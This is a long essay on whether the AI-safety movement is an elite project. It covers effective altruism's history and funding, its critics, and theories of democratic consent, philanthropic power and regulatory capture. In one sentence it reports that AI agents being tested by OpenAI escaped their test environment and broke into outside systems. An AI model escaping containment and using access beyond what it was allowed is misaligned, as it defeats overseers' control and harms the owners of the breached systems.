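# Is AI Safety an Elite Project? Democratic Consent, Policy Influence and the Charge of Ideological Capture

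## The AI-safety movement, its funders and its critics

The AI-safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, funders, nonprofits and campaigners who work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Critics call it an elite project, arguing that a small, well-funded network steers governments and public opinion towards its own fears about AI, while voters never get a real chance to weigh those fears. In October 2026, for instance, The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* that people close to the effective altruism movement had planned a campaign for a government-imposed slowdown of AI. It also alleged that they had used an open letter, signed in July by 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies, to further that campaign.

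The Stanford Review bases its case largely on ties to effective altruism. It links the leaders of one nonprofit that supported the letter to the movement through former jobs, a forum account and political donations, and it links a second nonprofit through its funders. These ties are decent evidence that a network exists, but much weaker evidence that the network caused anything. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into outside systems, so the signatories had reasons of their own to be alarmed.

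### The ideas behind the movement

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with money and careers. It grew from an argument the philosopher Peter Singer made in 1972. Most people agree that you should ruin your clothes to save a drowning child, and Singer argued that you should also give up comforts to save lives in other countries, because distance makes no moral difference. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their finance jobs in 2007 to launch GiveWell, which compares charities by their results. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Singer writes in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that donors have sent more than $2.6 billion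 to the charities GiveWell recommends, and that GiveWell estimates the money will save over 340,000 lives.

Some effective altruists shifted their focus from malaria to AI because they were used to reckoning in expected value, which New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation* explains as the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If a trillion people might live in the future, a project that cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million has an expected gain of a million lives, which almost no charity can match. This kind of reasoning leads to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions. It also makes existential risks (risks of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects) look like the most important problem.

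*The Economist* objected, in a leader that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, that nobody can really estimate such quantities, and that crude arithmetic lets even a small chance of extinction outweigh the needs of people now alive. This is a good objection to longtermism but a weaker one to AI safety, because someone who thinks AI could well kill everybody within a decade or two can justify the worry without appealing to future generations.

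EA and the AI-safety movement overlap heavily but are distinct. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but that global health and development has for years received much more money (Khaleej Times, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). Neither movement has a leader or a membership roll, so critics can easily attribute the actions of one part to the whole, and insiders can easily disown that part.

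### From mailing lists to AI companies

The movement began among people who wanted AI to arrive sooner. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), initially to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than humans at any cognitive task. Around 2005 its staff came to think that such a system might wipe out humanity, and they changed course. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford to study existential risks.

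Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, place both institutes in the culture of transhumanism, which looks forward to a "post-human" future. A rationalist culture that valued inconvenient truths and numerical reasoning then grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on the blog LessWrong. Critics faulted MIRI and FHI because only a minority of their people had a background in technical AI research. But those people wrote most of the early influential texts, and researchers still use their vocabulary, including "alignment" for making an AI's goals match human ones.

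They also knew the people who were building AI. Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, the first AI company whose stated mission was AGI, to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which set out the warning, became a bestseller and, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

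Large-scale funding began in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit working on AI risk, and joined Thiel, Sam Altman and others in pledging $1 billion to start OpenAI, then a nonprofit lab. Over the next few years influence passed from MIRI to people from effective altruism, above all the researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano and the philanthropist Karnofsky. They were less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. They expected AI to improve gradually and considered its safety problems tractable, so they thought it made sense to work inside the companies or close to them. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, which quickly became the movement's main grantmaker. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, fund the foundation, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

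The grant that matters most for the charge of elite steering is the $30 million over three years that the foundation gave OpenAI in 2017. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to oversee its safety and governance work with one other director, according to an announcement by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's own foundation. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* gives reasons for the grant beyond research, including "raising the general profile and legitimacy of work to reduce AI risk" and helping to shape policy discussions if transformative AI came near. The ambition to influence policy therefore goes back at least to 2017, and the foundation stated it publicly on its own website.

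The grant is still contentious within the movement. Some say it helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up the technology they fear. Others answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given safety concerns more influence at the company. Campos and Schiff use the dispute to show that the movement finds it so hard to learn from its own record because each side's case depends on what would have happened without the grant, which nobody can observe.

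After 2020 Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and others. Christiano also left and started a research nonprofit, which later incubated an organisation to audit the companies' models. The Standard notes that Karnofsky, once Dario Amodei's roommate, is now Daniela's husband. He also works at Anthropic. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, was an early investor in Anthropic. He was EA's most visible donor until his exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. Dario Amodei says he is not part of EA.

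### The turn to policy

Until late 2022 most of the movement's effort went into technical research. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI came into everyday use, including in legislators' families. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most eminent scientists in the field, resigned from Google, citing the risks. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, followed with a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of the top AI companies signed it. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) records many angry responses from AI-ethics researchers, including Joanna Bryson, who called the statement "openly regulatory interference".

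As AI became more prominent in the news, Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for AI policy, some of which pay for fellowships that place people in government offices. A growing number of national AI safety institutes and a series of international summits followed. Critics see this as purchased influence. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) instead argues that AI-safety researchers gave officials things they could use, namely structured tests with quantifiable results and proposals that fitted into existing regulation. The two explanations are compatible, since funders pay the people who write such proposals.

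Government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*, with Britain, Canada, Australia and the European Union among the sources. Defenders can say that the field no longer depends on one rich couple, while critics can say that taxpayers now help fund the couple's priorities. The figures are consistent with both views, and only the history of particular decisions could show which is right.

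### In what sense the movement is an elite one

Campos and Schiff call AI safety an "elite-led project" in a narrower sense than the movement's accusers do. Its founders treated AI risk as a set of technical problems, even though they thought it threatened everybody. Campaigners on climate change and animal welfare presented theirs as social problems from early on, which gave ordinary people something to do, such as eating less meat, recycling or marching. If progress requires advanced computer science, the public can do little to help. The movement therefore grew without the clubs, walkouts and small donations that sustain a mass movement, and it came to depend on a handful of wealthy donors. The Bankman-Fried case showed the risks of that dependence. Transformer reported that a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of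 hundred people.

In their view, the AI-safety movement most closely resembles other expert-driven efforts, such as the nuclear safety community and the open-source internet community. Nuclear safety specialists are few and highly trained, and their advice affects millions of people who never asked for it, yet few people call their work a conspiracy. The objection to AI safety as an "elite" project therefore can't be only that a small group holds power.

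The AI-safety movement is unusually close to the industry it worries about. Campos and Schiff borrow a comparison to dedicated environmental activists who are close friends with oil executives. Such friendships may help people learn from each other, but they may also discourage funders from backing anything that AI companies would find too hostile.

The best demographic figures on effective altruists come from the 2024 EA Survey, reported by David Moss and Willem Sleegers of the research group Rethink Priorities. Of its 2,078 respondents, 68.8% were men and 75% were white, and the median age was 31. About 70% leaned left, 4.5% leaned right and 7.3% called themselves libertarian. Almost 30% had attended a university ranked in the top 25. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, observe that this profile makes the movement easy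 to caricature as elitist and out of touch.

These numbers support fairly well the complaint that a narrow slice of society is deciding which risks deserve attention, but they don't measure how much influence that slice has. Moss and Sleegers add that nobody knows the true composition of EA, and they suspect that less engaged people are missing from the sample. The respondents are also effective altruists in general, many of whom work on poverty or animals, or simply give money away. Showing influence would require tracing a particular policy from the people who proposed it to the officials who adopted it, and then asking whether it would have passed without the proposers.

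### Three groups of critics

Academics and AI-ethics researchers, who mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance, think the elite wants power without accountability. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, whose members have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres go much further in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, tracing the drive for AGI to twentieth-century eugenics and arguing that its proponents use the language of safety to centralise power. (TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, EA and longtermism.) Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label explains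 anything, and an idea's origins do not settle whether it is true. *Whose Safety?* (2026) objects that AI companies design their own safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation, a simpler complaint that does not depend on where the ideas came from.

Critics on the political right, and investors who want AI built faster, suspect that the elite wants to control the technology and everyone else's use of it. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) reported that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence-software company Palantir, likened AI-safety advocates to a Leninist vanguard because both claim special knowledge of the future and conclude that an enlightened few must restrict everyone else for their own good. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulation that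 hurts start-ups. tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv* reported that many observers found this hypocritical, because the venture fund Sacks co-founded was backing a company that makes AI tools for government contractors. In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a White House memo attacked the movement in similar terms.

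Some of the harshest criticism comes from people who share the movement's fears. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026), who co-founded the Center for AI Safety, argues that utilitarians at AI companies want a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Others complain mainly of insularity. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, said in a survey of 17 AI-safety experts reported by Transformer that outsiders struggle to trust the movement's stated motives because those motives tend to produce the same outcomes as "deliberate power-seeking".

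These groups disagree on whether AI is dangerous. Trump has called the warnings a "hoax", according to Mother Jones' *The Trump administration's hard-on for AI, explained* (2026), and the right fears that effective altruists will stop AI. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, regards the idea of imminent superintelligence as speculative hype with cult-like beliefs behind it, though she blames the industry for it, while Trump blames the industry's opponents. Hendrycks and Williams think the danger is real and the movement too soft on those who create it, and Williams fears that effective altruists can't stop AI.

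The disagreement affects how each group reads the evidence. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, identify the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as one of the root differences between AI-ethics and AI-safety researchers, and note that it affects how far each side believes the other is acting in good faith. Someone who thinks the risk is invented will look for a hidden motive behind the $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, while someone who thinks it is real will ask why the money went to a company building AI. The complaint about consent doesn't depend on this disagreement, because a person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten and a person who puts it at zero can both ask whether the public had a say in what governments did about it.

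## What it means to shape democratic consent, and when that is wrong

Democratic consent is the public's acceptance of a policy, given through elections, representatives or open debate in which people can hear and weigh the alternatives. All campaigners try to shape it, including trade unions, churches, oil companies and governments. Trying to change voters' minds can't by itself make a campaign illegitimate, because then no politics would be legitimate. So critics of the AI-safety movement have to point to something besides its influence, and people have argued for about a century over what makes influence illegitimate.

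### Manufacture, engineering and filters

The phrase "manufacture of consent" comes from *Public Opinion* (1922), by the American journalist Walter Lippmann. People now use it as an accusation, but Lippmann was mostly describing how politics works. He thought public affairs had grown too large for anybody to know at first hand, so citizens act on pictures of events they never see, many of them supplied by leaders and newspapers. A leader who wants a new policy begins by voicing a feeling the crowd already has, as Mark Antony does with the followers of Brutus. He then attaches a programme to that feeling, though plenty of other programmes would have fitted it just as well.

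Lippmann wrote that wise leaders seek "a certain measure of consent" by taking at least their subordinates into their confidence. He thought there was always some illusion in this, because most people lack the time or background to appreciate the choices they face. He also noticed that leaders have the most freedom when a policy's results are hidden or postponed. A law to prevent a future AI disaster fits this description, since nobody will see the disaster it prevented. Public support for such a law may therefore be fairly easy to get and not worth much as evidence. But the same is true of public support for leaving AI alone, because the harms of doing so would also come later.

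He concluded that a "specialized class" has to manage most common interests. He called this class irresponsible because it acts on information the public lacks and the public can judge it only after the fact. His remedy was to insist that officials put their acts on record and that somebody measure the results. This works tolerably well for housing or public health, but badly for a danger that hasn't happened yet, where there is little to measure and people disagree about what would count as success.

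In *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations profession, defined his subject as the use of scientific principles and tried practices to get people to support ideas and programmes, and he considered it the essence of democracy. The engineer of consent finds out what the public believes and whom it trusts, picks themes that appeal to its motives, and stages events that will make news. He also gets the leaders of other groups to organise their own events, which sets off a chain reaction, and he need not be visible to his audience.

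Bernays defended this partly on grounds of urgency. He put the average American adult's schooling at six years and argued that a leader in a crisis often can't wait for everybody to understand. He admitted that demagogues could use the same techniques just as successfully. His safeguards were the leader's duty to educate people as fully as possible and the consultant's duty to turn down antisocial clients. Both depend on the persuader's conscience, which the audience cannot check.

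An organiser who stays hidden is a problem even if his cause is good. Someone who sees ten groups demanding the same law will reasonably count them as ten separate judgements. If one person prompted all ten, that count is too high, even if every group sincerely believes what it says. The Stanford Review accuses AI-safety groups of causing roughly this kind of overcounting with the July letter.

Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky borrowed Lippmann's phrase for a theory that doesn't require an organiser. Herman and Chomsky (1988), in *Manufacturing Consent*, argue that American news passes through five filters before it reaches the public:

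1. Large, profit-seeking companies own the main media.
2. Advertisers provide most of the income.
3. Reporters rely on government, business, and experts whom government and business fund and approve.
4. Organised complaint, which they call "flak", punishes outlets that stray.
5. Anticommunism works as a national religion that rules some opinions out.

Journalists can work within these filters with complete integrity and never notice them. As evidence Herman and Chomsky cite the British radical press of the early nineteenth century, which the authorities tried and failed to destroy with libel prosecutions and special taxes. Parliament repealed the taxes between 1853 and 1869, and a new local daily press sprang up, but not one new local working-class daily appeared in the rest of the century. Newspapers had become too expensive to start. A national weekly cost under £1,000 to launch in 1837,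 and a London daily cost £50,000 in 1867. (A weekly and a daily aren't quite comparable, but the gap is large.)

The third filter matters most for AI safety. If a few donors decide which experts get fellowships and salaries, officials may hear a narrow range of sincere opinions, and a critic can make this complaint without alleging a plot. But because the complaint grants that the experts are sincere, their sincerity is no defence, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against the charge. A critic who uses the theory ought to name a view that the money kept out and give some reason to think officials would otherwise have heard it. The critic should also apply the theory to the AI companies, which have far more money and pay experts too.

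### Consent as something people could have refused

Lippmann, Bernays, and Herman and Chomsky mostly explain how elites obtain consent, while deliberative democrats try to say when consent is worth having. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free and open discussion, where only the better argument can compel people to change their minds. No real parliament comes close to this ideal, but it provides a standard for criticising actual debates.

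Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens who are sure they are right must still answer those who disagree. Scientists can reach the truth faster by ignoring long-disproved views, but citizens can't treat each other this way, because political decisions coerce people who have an equal right to make the law. Her example is a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. She may be certain that he is wrong, but she still owes him an answer to his actual objections, so that he can come to accept the rule himself and not merely obey it. Answering him also puts her own view at risk. For example, if the rule were against vegan diets, she might lose the argument.

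On this account, a campaign may change people's views a great deal, but it is wrong for it to get a policy adopted without ever addressing the objections of those who will live under it.

Nobody has time to examine the reasons for every policy, and Lafont accepts that citizens must delegate. She rejects only what she calls politically blind deference, which means deferring to someone when you have no reason to expect their decisions to match your own interests, values and aims. If you know nothing about reactor design, you can still defer to a nuclear regulator without doing so blindly, provided you have some reason to think the regulator wants what you want. Choosing freely to defer doesn't make the deference any less blind. She argues that citizens who hand every decision to a dictator don't live in a democracy, even if they can take the power back later.

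The public can consent to AI policy without understanding machine learning, but it needs some reason to think its advisers share its aims. Most voters and most AI-safety researchers want to avoid dying in an AI disaster, so it looks reasonable for voters to defer to researchers on how to prevent one. A voter who cares mainly about the next twenty years has less reason to defer to a longtermist on how much present benefit to give up for people who may live in a million years.

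The political theorist Robert Goodin thinks Lafont demands too much. In *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference* (2020), he points out that nobody can have full endorsement if it means complete consensus, and that there are many sensible ways to rely on others without doing so blindly. He imagines a citizen who defers to majorities because she has read an argument that they are the most likely to be correct. Lafont replies that this citizen is still deferring blindly, since the correct decision might go against her values, and since she can't make a belief her own without knowing what follows from it. Lafont's examples are questions like abortion and the privatisation of pensions, and for those she seems right. Her reply is weaker for questions like how much weight a bridge will bear. AI policy involves both kinds of question, often in the same law.

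### The objection to philanthropic power

A donor could satisfy Lafont by giving reasons and answering every critic, and still have far more say than anybody else. Some political theorists consider that wrong in itself, the best known being the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich. His *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?* describes foundations as plutocratic voices with little accountability, generous tax subsidies, and a licence to follow the donor's preferences for ever. In an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he proposes replacing the American tax deduction for gifts with a flat credit, but says the ultrawealthy would have enormous power even with no tax advantage.

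Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, asks who should be in control rather than whether donors mean well. In a podcast interview, the Prindle Institute's *Emma Saunders-Hastings* (2022), she describes two harms that gifts can cause even when they do a lot of good. One is that citizens lose control over matters they ought to decide together. The Gates Foundation, for example, offered to help American states apply for federal education money if they could show that they were in line with the foundation's priorities for school reform. Nobody was corrupt, and the officials presumably wanted better schools, but rich people's preferences still helped to settle education policy because they had something to offer.

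The other harm is paternalism. Saunders-Hastings defines it as trying to influence someone for her own good in a way that expresses the belief that she is worse than you at choosing or acting for herself. This needn't involve force. Giving a poor person ten dollars' worth of soap because you don't trust her with ten dollars is paternalistic, but giving vaccines in a country where money can't buy them needn't be, because the reason for giving in that form is different. Similarly, a campaigner is being paternalistic if they hide a reassuring fact about AI because the public might relax too much, but not if they tell people something frightening about it.

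Lechterman (2022), in *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it*, distinguishes two threats slightly differently. The first is that private donors take over decisions about basic justice, such as poverty relief, schooling and police protection, which he thinks citizens must control themselves. The second is that wealth turns into political influence, because donors pay for the organisations in which people form and debate their opinions. To address the second, he proposes giving every citizen an equal voucher to spend on the nonprofits of their choice and selling extra vouchers at a rising price.

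Most AI-safety donations, such as those to research and think tanks, raise only Lechterman's second worry. He wants private money to support civil society, and objects only to people's unequal ability to give it. Paying for the state's work of protecting people from dangerous AI looks more like privately funding the police, which he thinks should be temporary at best.

The two theorists reviewed each other's books in 2023 and disagreed about how to tell which matters are public. Lechterman wanted a principle for this, and said that without one, somebody could argue that Americans have approved of philanthropy's large role by never voting for a bigger state. Saunders-Hastings, in *Critical Dialogue*, answers that you can't know whether something is a public problem before asking the people it affects. The naming of art galleries, for example, was a private matter until it involved the Sacklers,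 the family whose company sold the opioid OxyContin. She adds that a national election doesn't show consent if the communities concerned are complaining. She objects to large conditional gifts because they close off options before the public can consider them.

This makes her account more useful than Lechterman's for a new issue like AI, where the public is still forming its view of what the problem is. It is also harder to apply, because honest people can disagree about whether a debate has ended too early.

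### The pluralist reply

Reich himself defends foundations with two arguments in the essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013). The pluralism argument is that foundations weaken government orthodoxy because many different people get to decide which public goods to provide. The discovery argument is that foundations can run slow and risky experiments that neither companies nor elected officials would attempt. Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors*, one of several replies to him, also stresses that foundations can attend to needs that majorities neglect.

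AI safety seems a good example of discovery. Donors funded the field when hardly any government was interested, and several governments have since funded it too. However, the argument only works if somebody answerable to voters assessed the results and chose to adopt them. If the donors also paid the assessors, the assessment was not independent.

The lawyer Paul Brest, a former foundation president, defends funded advocacy. In Boston Review's *Policy Advocates* he credits it with standing up to the cigarette, fast-food, coal and oil industries. He concedes that conservative foundations used the same freedom to build think tanks that promoted deregulation, a cause corporations were often funding anyway. He finds no politically or constitutionally plausible standard for distinguishing advocacy that adds to pluralism from advocacy that undermines it. He would permit both because he predicts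 a ban would leave corporate lobbyists largely unopposed. This is a decent argument for a general rule, but it doesn't show that any particular funder is doing good, and Brest doesn't claim it does.

Others deny that foundations are unaccountable. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* compares them to federal judges, whom voters can't remove but who still respond to public opinion. The comparison is only partly reassuring because judges, unlike most foundations, usually have to publish their reasons.

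How much the pluralist reply helps the AI-safety movement depends on the comparison. The movement's donors are a modest counterweight to the AI companies, but a researcher in the field who disagrees with the outlook of Coefficient Giving, the main grantmaker, has fewer funders to turn to. Recruiting thousands of small donors would help such researchers but wouldn't make the field democratic. Saunders-Hastings calls "giving circles", in which middle-class donors pool their money and vote on how to spend it, deliberative but aristocratic, because the recipients have no vote.

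### Five tests and four cases

This report assembles the following five tests from these writers' arguments. None of the writers proposes them as a set, and someone else could reasonably draw up a different list.

1. Disclosure: the audience can find out who is paying for the persuasion and who directs it.
2. Truthfulness: the persuaders say what they believe, and don't create an impression they know to be false.
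3. An open chance to answer: opponents learn of the proposal in time to put their case to the same audience before the decision.
4. Reversibility: voters, or officials whom voters can remove, are able to undo the decision at a tolerable cost.
5. Equality of voice: nobody has much more influence than others merely because of wealth or connections.

Imagine four cases involving a proposed law that would require a licence to train the most powerful AI models. In the first, a billionaire buys a full-page advertisement in every national newspaper to argue for the law under their own name. In the second, the billionaire secretly pays the staff and travel costs of a group called Parents for Safe AI, which presents itself as a spontaneous movement. In the third, a university scientist privately tells a minister about a danger from AI that the public has never heard of. In the fourth, a foundation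 pays the salary of an official who will help to draft the law.

| Case | Disclosure | Truthfulness | Chance to answer | Reversibility | Equality of voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed advertisement | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Secretly funded group | Fail | Fail | Partial | Pass | Fail |
| Private briefing | Fail | Pass | Fail | Depends on the minister | Fail |
| Official on a foundation salary | Pass if published | Pass | Partial | Pass if the ministry can replace the money | Fail |

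All four cases fail the test of equal voice, but so does probably almost every political act by anyone important, so that test can't separate the innocent cases from the guilty ones. If the billionaire didn't run his advertisement, wealth would be no more equally distributed, and other billionaires would have more influence. It makes more sense to treat unequal voice as a reason to change the rules for everybody, as Lechterman's vouchers would, and to blame individuals only for things they control, like whether they sign their name.

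The secretly funded group is the clearest case of wrongdoing. The parents in it may be real and sincere, but legislators will wrongly conclude from its existence that many people cared enough to organise unprompted. Opponents can answer the group's arguments, but they don't know to ask who is paying for it.

There is still a case for secrecy. In 1958 the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, to hand over its membership lists, because exposure had put members in danger of reprisals. Disclosure can silence the weak, which conflicts with equality of voice. But this argument doesn't really help the billionaire, because he has little to fear and naming one large funder doesn't expose any parents.

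The scientist fails more tests than the advertiser, but most people would think she did the right thing, or even that she had a duty to do it. This suggests that the tests apply more to decisions than to conversations. Officials routinely hear from people in private. The minister would do wrong if he then pushed the law through while hiding the reason for it, or refused to hear from any scientist who disagreed with her.

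If the foundation chose the official whose salary it pays, or would stop paying if the draft changed, the case resembles the Gates grants. If the ministry chose freely and could pay the salary itself next year, the arrangement looks more like an ordinary gift. Publishing the arrangement helps, but outsiders still can't answer what the official says in a drafting meeting. Disclosure alone therefore seems too weak a standard here, though it is nearly enough for a newspaper advertisement.

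The tests can also conflict. Suppose the scientist's danger is a method for making a weapon. Explaining it fully to the public would let opponents respond, but it would also give the method to anyone who wanted it. Limits on political advertising spending make voices more equal, but they may take away an unpopular side's only means of answering a popular one. Reversibility is also hard to apply because a decision not to regulate can be just as hard to undo as a law. Parliament can quickly repeal a licensing scheme, but it may not be able to recall an AI system that thousands of people have already copied.

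### Whether expertise or an emergency is an excuse

Experts who fail a test sometimes defend themselves by saying that they know better. On matters of fact they often do, and Lafont's account allows the public to rely on them, but the defence is much weaker on matters of value. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss the related problem of who should choose the values that AI systems follow. They argue that experts would be justified in imposing the right values if they could be certain of them, but that nobody can claim such certainty because reasonable people disagree deeply about values. On their account, public participation is an attempt to make up for the lack of certainty.

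They don't think participation fills it easily. Any democratic procedure rests on values, such as an equal vote for everybody, that somebody might reasonably reject. (The same objection applies to the five tests.) And what everybody can agree on may be too thin to regulate anything. They also point out that experts can avoid coercing people by leaving them alternatives. If your AI assistant refuses to buy meat, you aren't coerced as long as you can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. They favour a mixture of expert judgement and public input.

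People who think the experts are wrong cannot opt out of a licensing law. So experts can reasonably ask the public to trust them about what an AI system did in a test, but their opinions on how much risk is worth running for how much benefit should count no more than anyone else's.

Emergencies are a better excuse for bypassing consent, because sometimes there isn't time to seek it. But Lippmann noticed that leaders seek consent only when they think debate won't strengthen the opposition too much or delay action too long, and they judge this themselves. Anybody who wants to avoid debate has a motive to see an emergency. That applies equally to people who fear an AI catastrophe and people who say their country must win an AI race.

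It seems reasonable to postpone some tests in an emergency, but not to cancel them. Lechterman similarly welcomes private aid in a crisis, as long as it is temporary and leads back to public control. Suppose the minister believes the scientist and orders the AI companies to stop training their largest models that night. He can justify keeping the details secret while publishing them would be dangerous, but not lying about why he acted. He should put an end date on the order and give his reasons to parliament, where others can disagree with him.

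An emergency that lasts ten years is different because it leaves time for several elections. The AI-safety movement has been warning of roughly the same danger since before Bostrom's 2014 bestseller, so it can't use a general lack of time as an excuse. It has often not needed that excuse, because it has made many of its warnings in books and open letters that anyone could read and answer.

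## Capture, ideological capture and ordinary advocacy

Even if everyone who warns a government about AI did so openly, truthfully and in time for others to reply, a critic could still complain that officials had stopped taking anybody else seriously. Critics usually call this "capture". Economists gave the word a fairly precise meaning, but it has become looser as people have applied it to officials' beliefs as well as to their pay and prospects.

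### From bought regulators to persuaded ones

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler, treats regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. This challenged the once-common assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public from market failures. Stigler's best-known line is that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". People now trace the idea of regulatory capture to him, although the article never uses the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

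ProMarket (2021) explains that Stigler borrowed his mechanism from the economist Mancur Olson. A rule that keeps out new competitors might be worth millions to each of five firms and cost each of their customers a few dollars a year. Hardly any of the customers will notice, but the firms know what the rule is worth and can easily organise to get it. They can also offer politicians campaign money or a job after they leave office.

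The small group in this mechanism need not be an industry. AI-safety donors and researchers are also few and care a great deal, while most of the public thinks mostly about other things. Olson's logic therefore predicts that they will have more influence than their numbers warrant, and it predicts the same of the AI companies, which are fewer still and have far more money at stake.

Stigler's test of the theory was much weaker than the theory itself. He told researchers to infer a law's true purpose from who gained by it. But every policy moves income around, as the economist Roger Noll pointed out, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

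His theory also does little to account for regulators who take no bribes, want no job in the industry, and side with it anyway. Kwak (2014), a law professor, tries to explain them in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. In the two decades before the crisis of 2007–2009, American bank regulators generally adopted the policies that banks wanted, and many seem to have sincerely believed that free financial markets were good for the public. Kwak suggests that three things, besides the arguments themselves, helped persuade them.

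The first is identity. People trust members of their own group more, even in experiments that assign groups at random or on trivial grounds. Regulators and bank lobbyists were often the same kind of people at different points in their careers, and 148 former employees of the financial agencies registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. When staff from a new consumer-protection bureau visited a large bank in 2010, an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the bank's existing regulator.

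Another is status. In one experiment, researchers gave some players a star, supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random. Other players then offered the players with stars more money in a bargaining game. Bankers had wealth and glamour, and several Nobel laureates in economics supported their theories.

Kwak's third mechanism is relationships, which make it harder to act against people you have met and liked. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman attended a meeting at the US Treasury where the only material benefit was cookies. He left more sympathetic to the officials and wrote that he had "been corrupted, a little".

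Kwak calls this cultural capture. He expects it to matter most when an issue is technical, experts disagree, and officials can't judge the arguments, because people then rely on those they trust. These conditions largely hold in AI policy.

### What a proof of capture requires

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars and journalists diagnose capture far too easily. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law regulating railways. Olney predicted that the regulator would come to see things the railways' way. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only that Olney, who had an interest in the matter, expected capture to happen.

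They define capture as a process that repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should therefore do three things:

1. Offer a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one specific enough that somebody could show it to be mistaken.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the interest of the group.
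3. Show that the group acted with the intention of causing the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Motive and benefit don't prove capture. If a son quarrelled bitterly with his father a few days before the father was murdered, the police should question the son, but the quarrel alone wouldn't be enough to convict him.

Kwak describes a lawsuit that shows how demanding this is. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank for charging late fees on credit cards, which she said broke her state's law. During the case, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, so Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had put its card business. Twenty-five states backed Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won.

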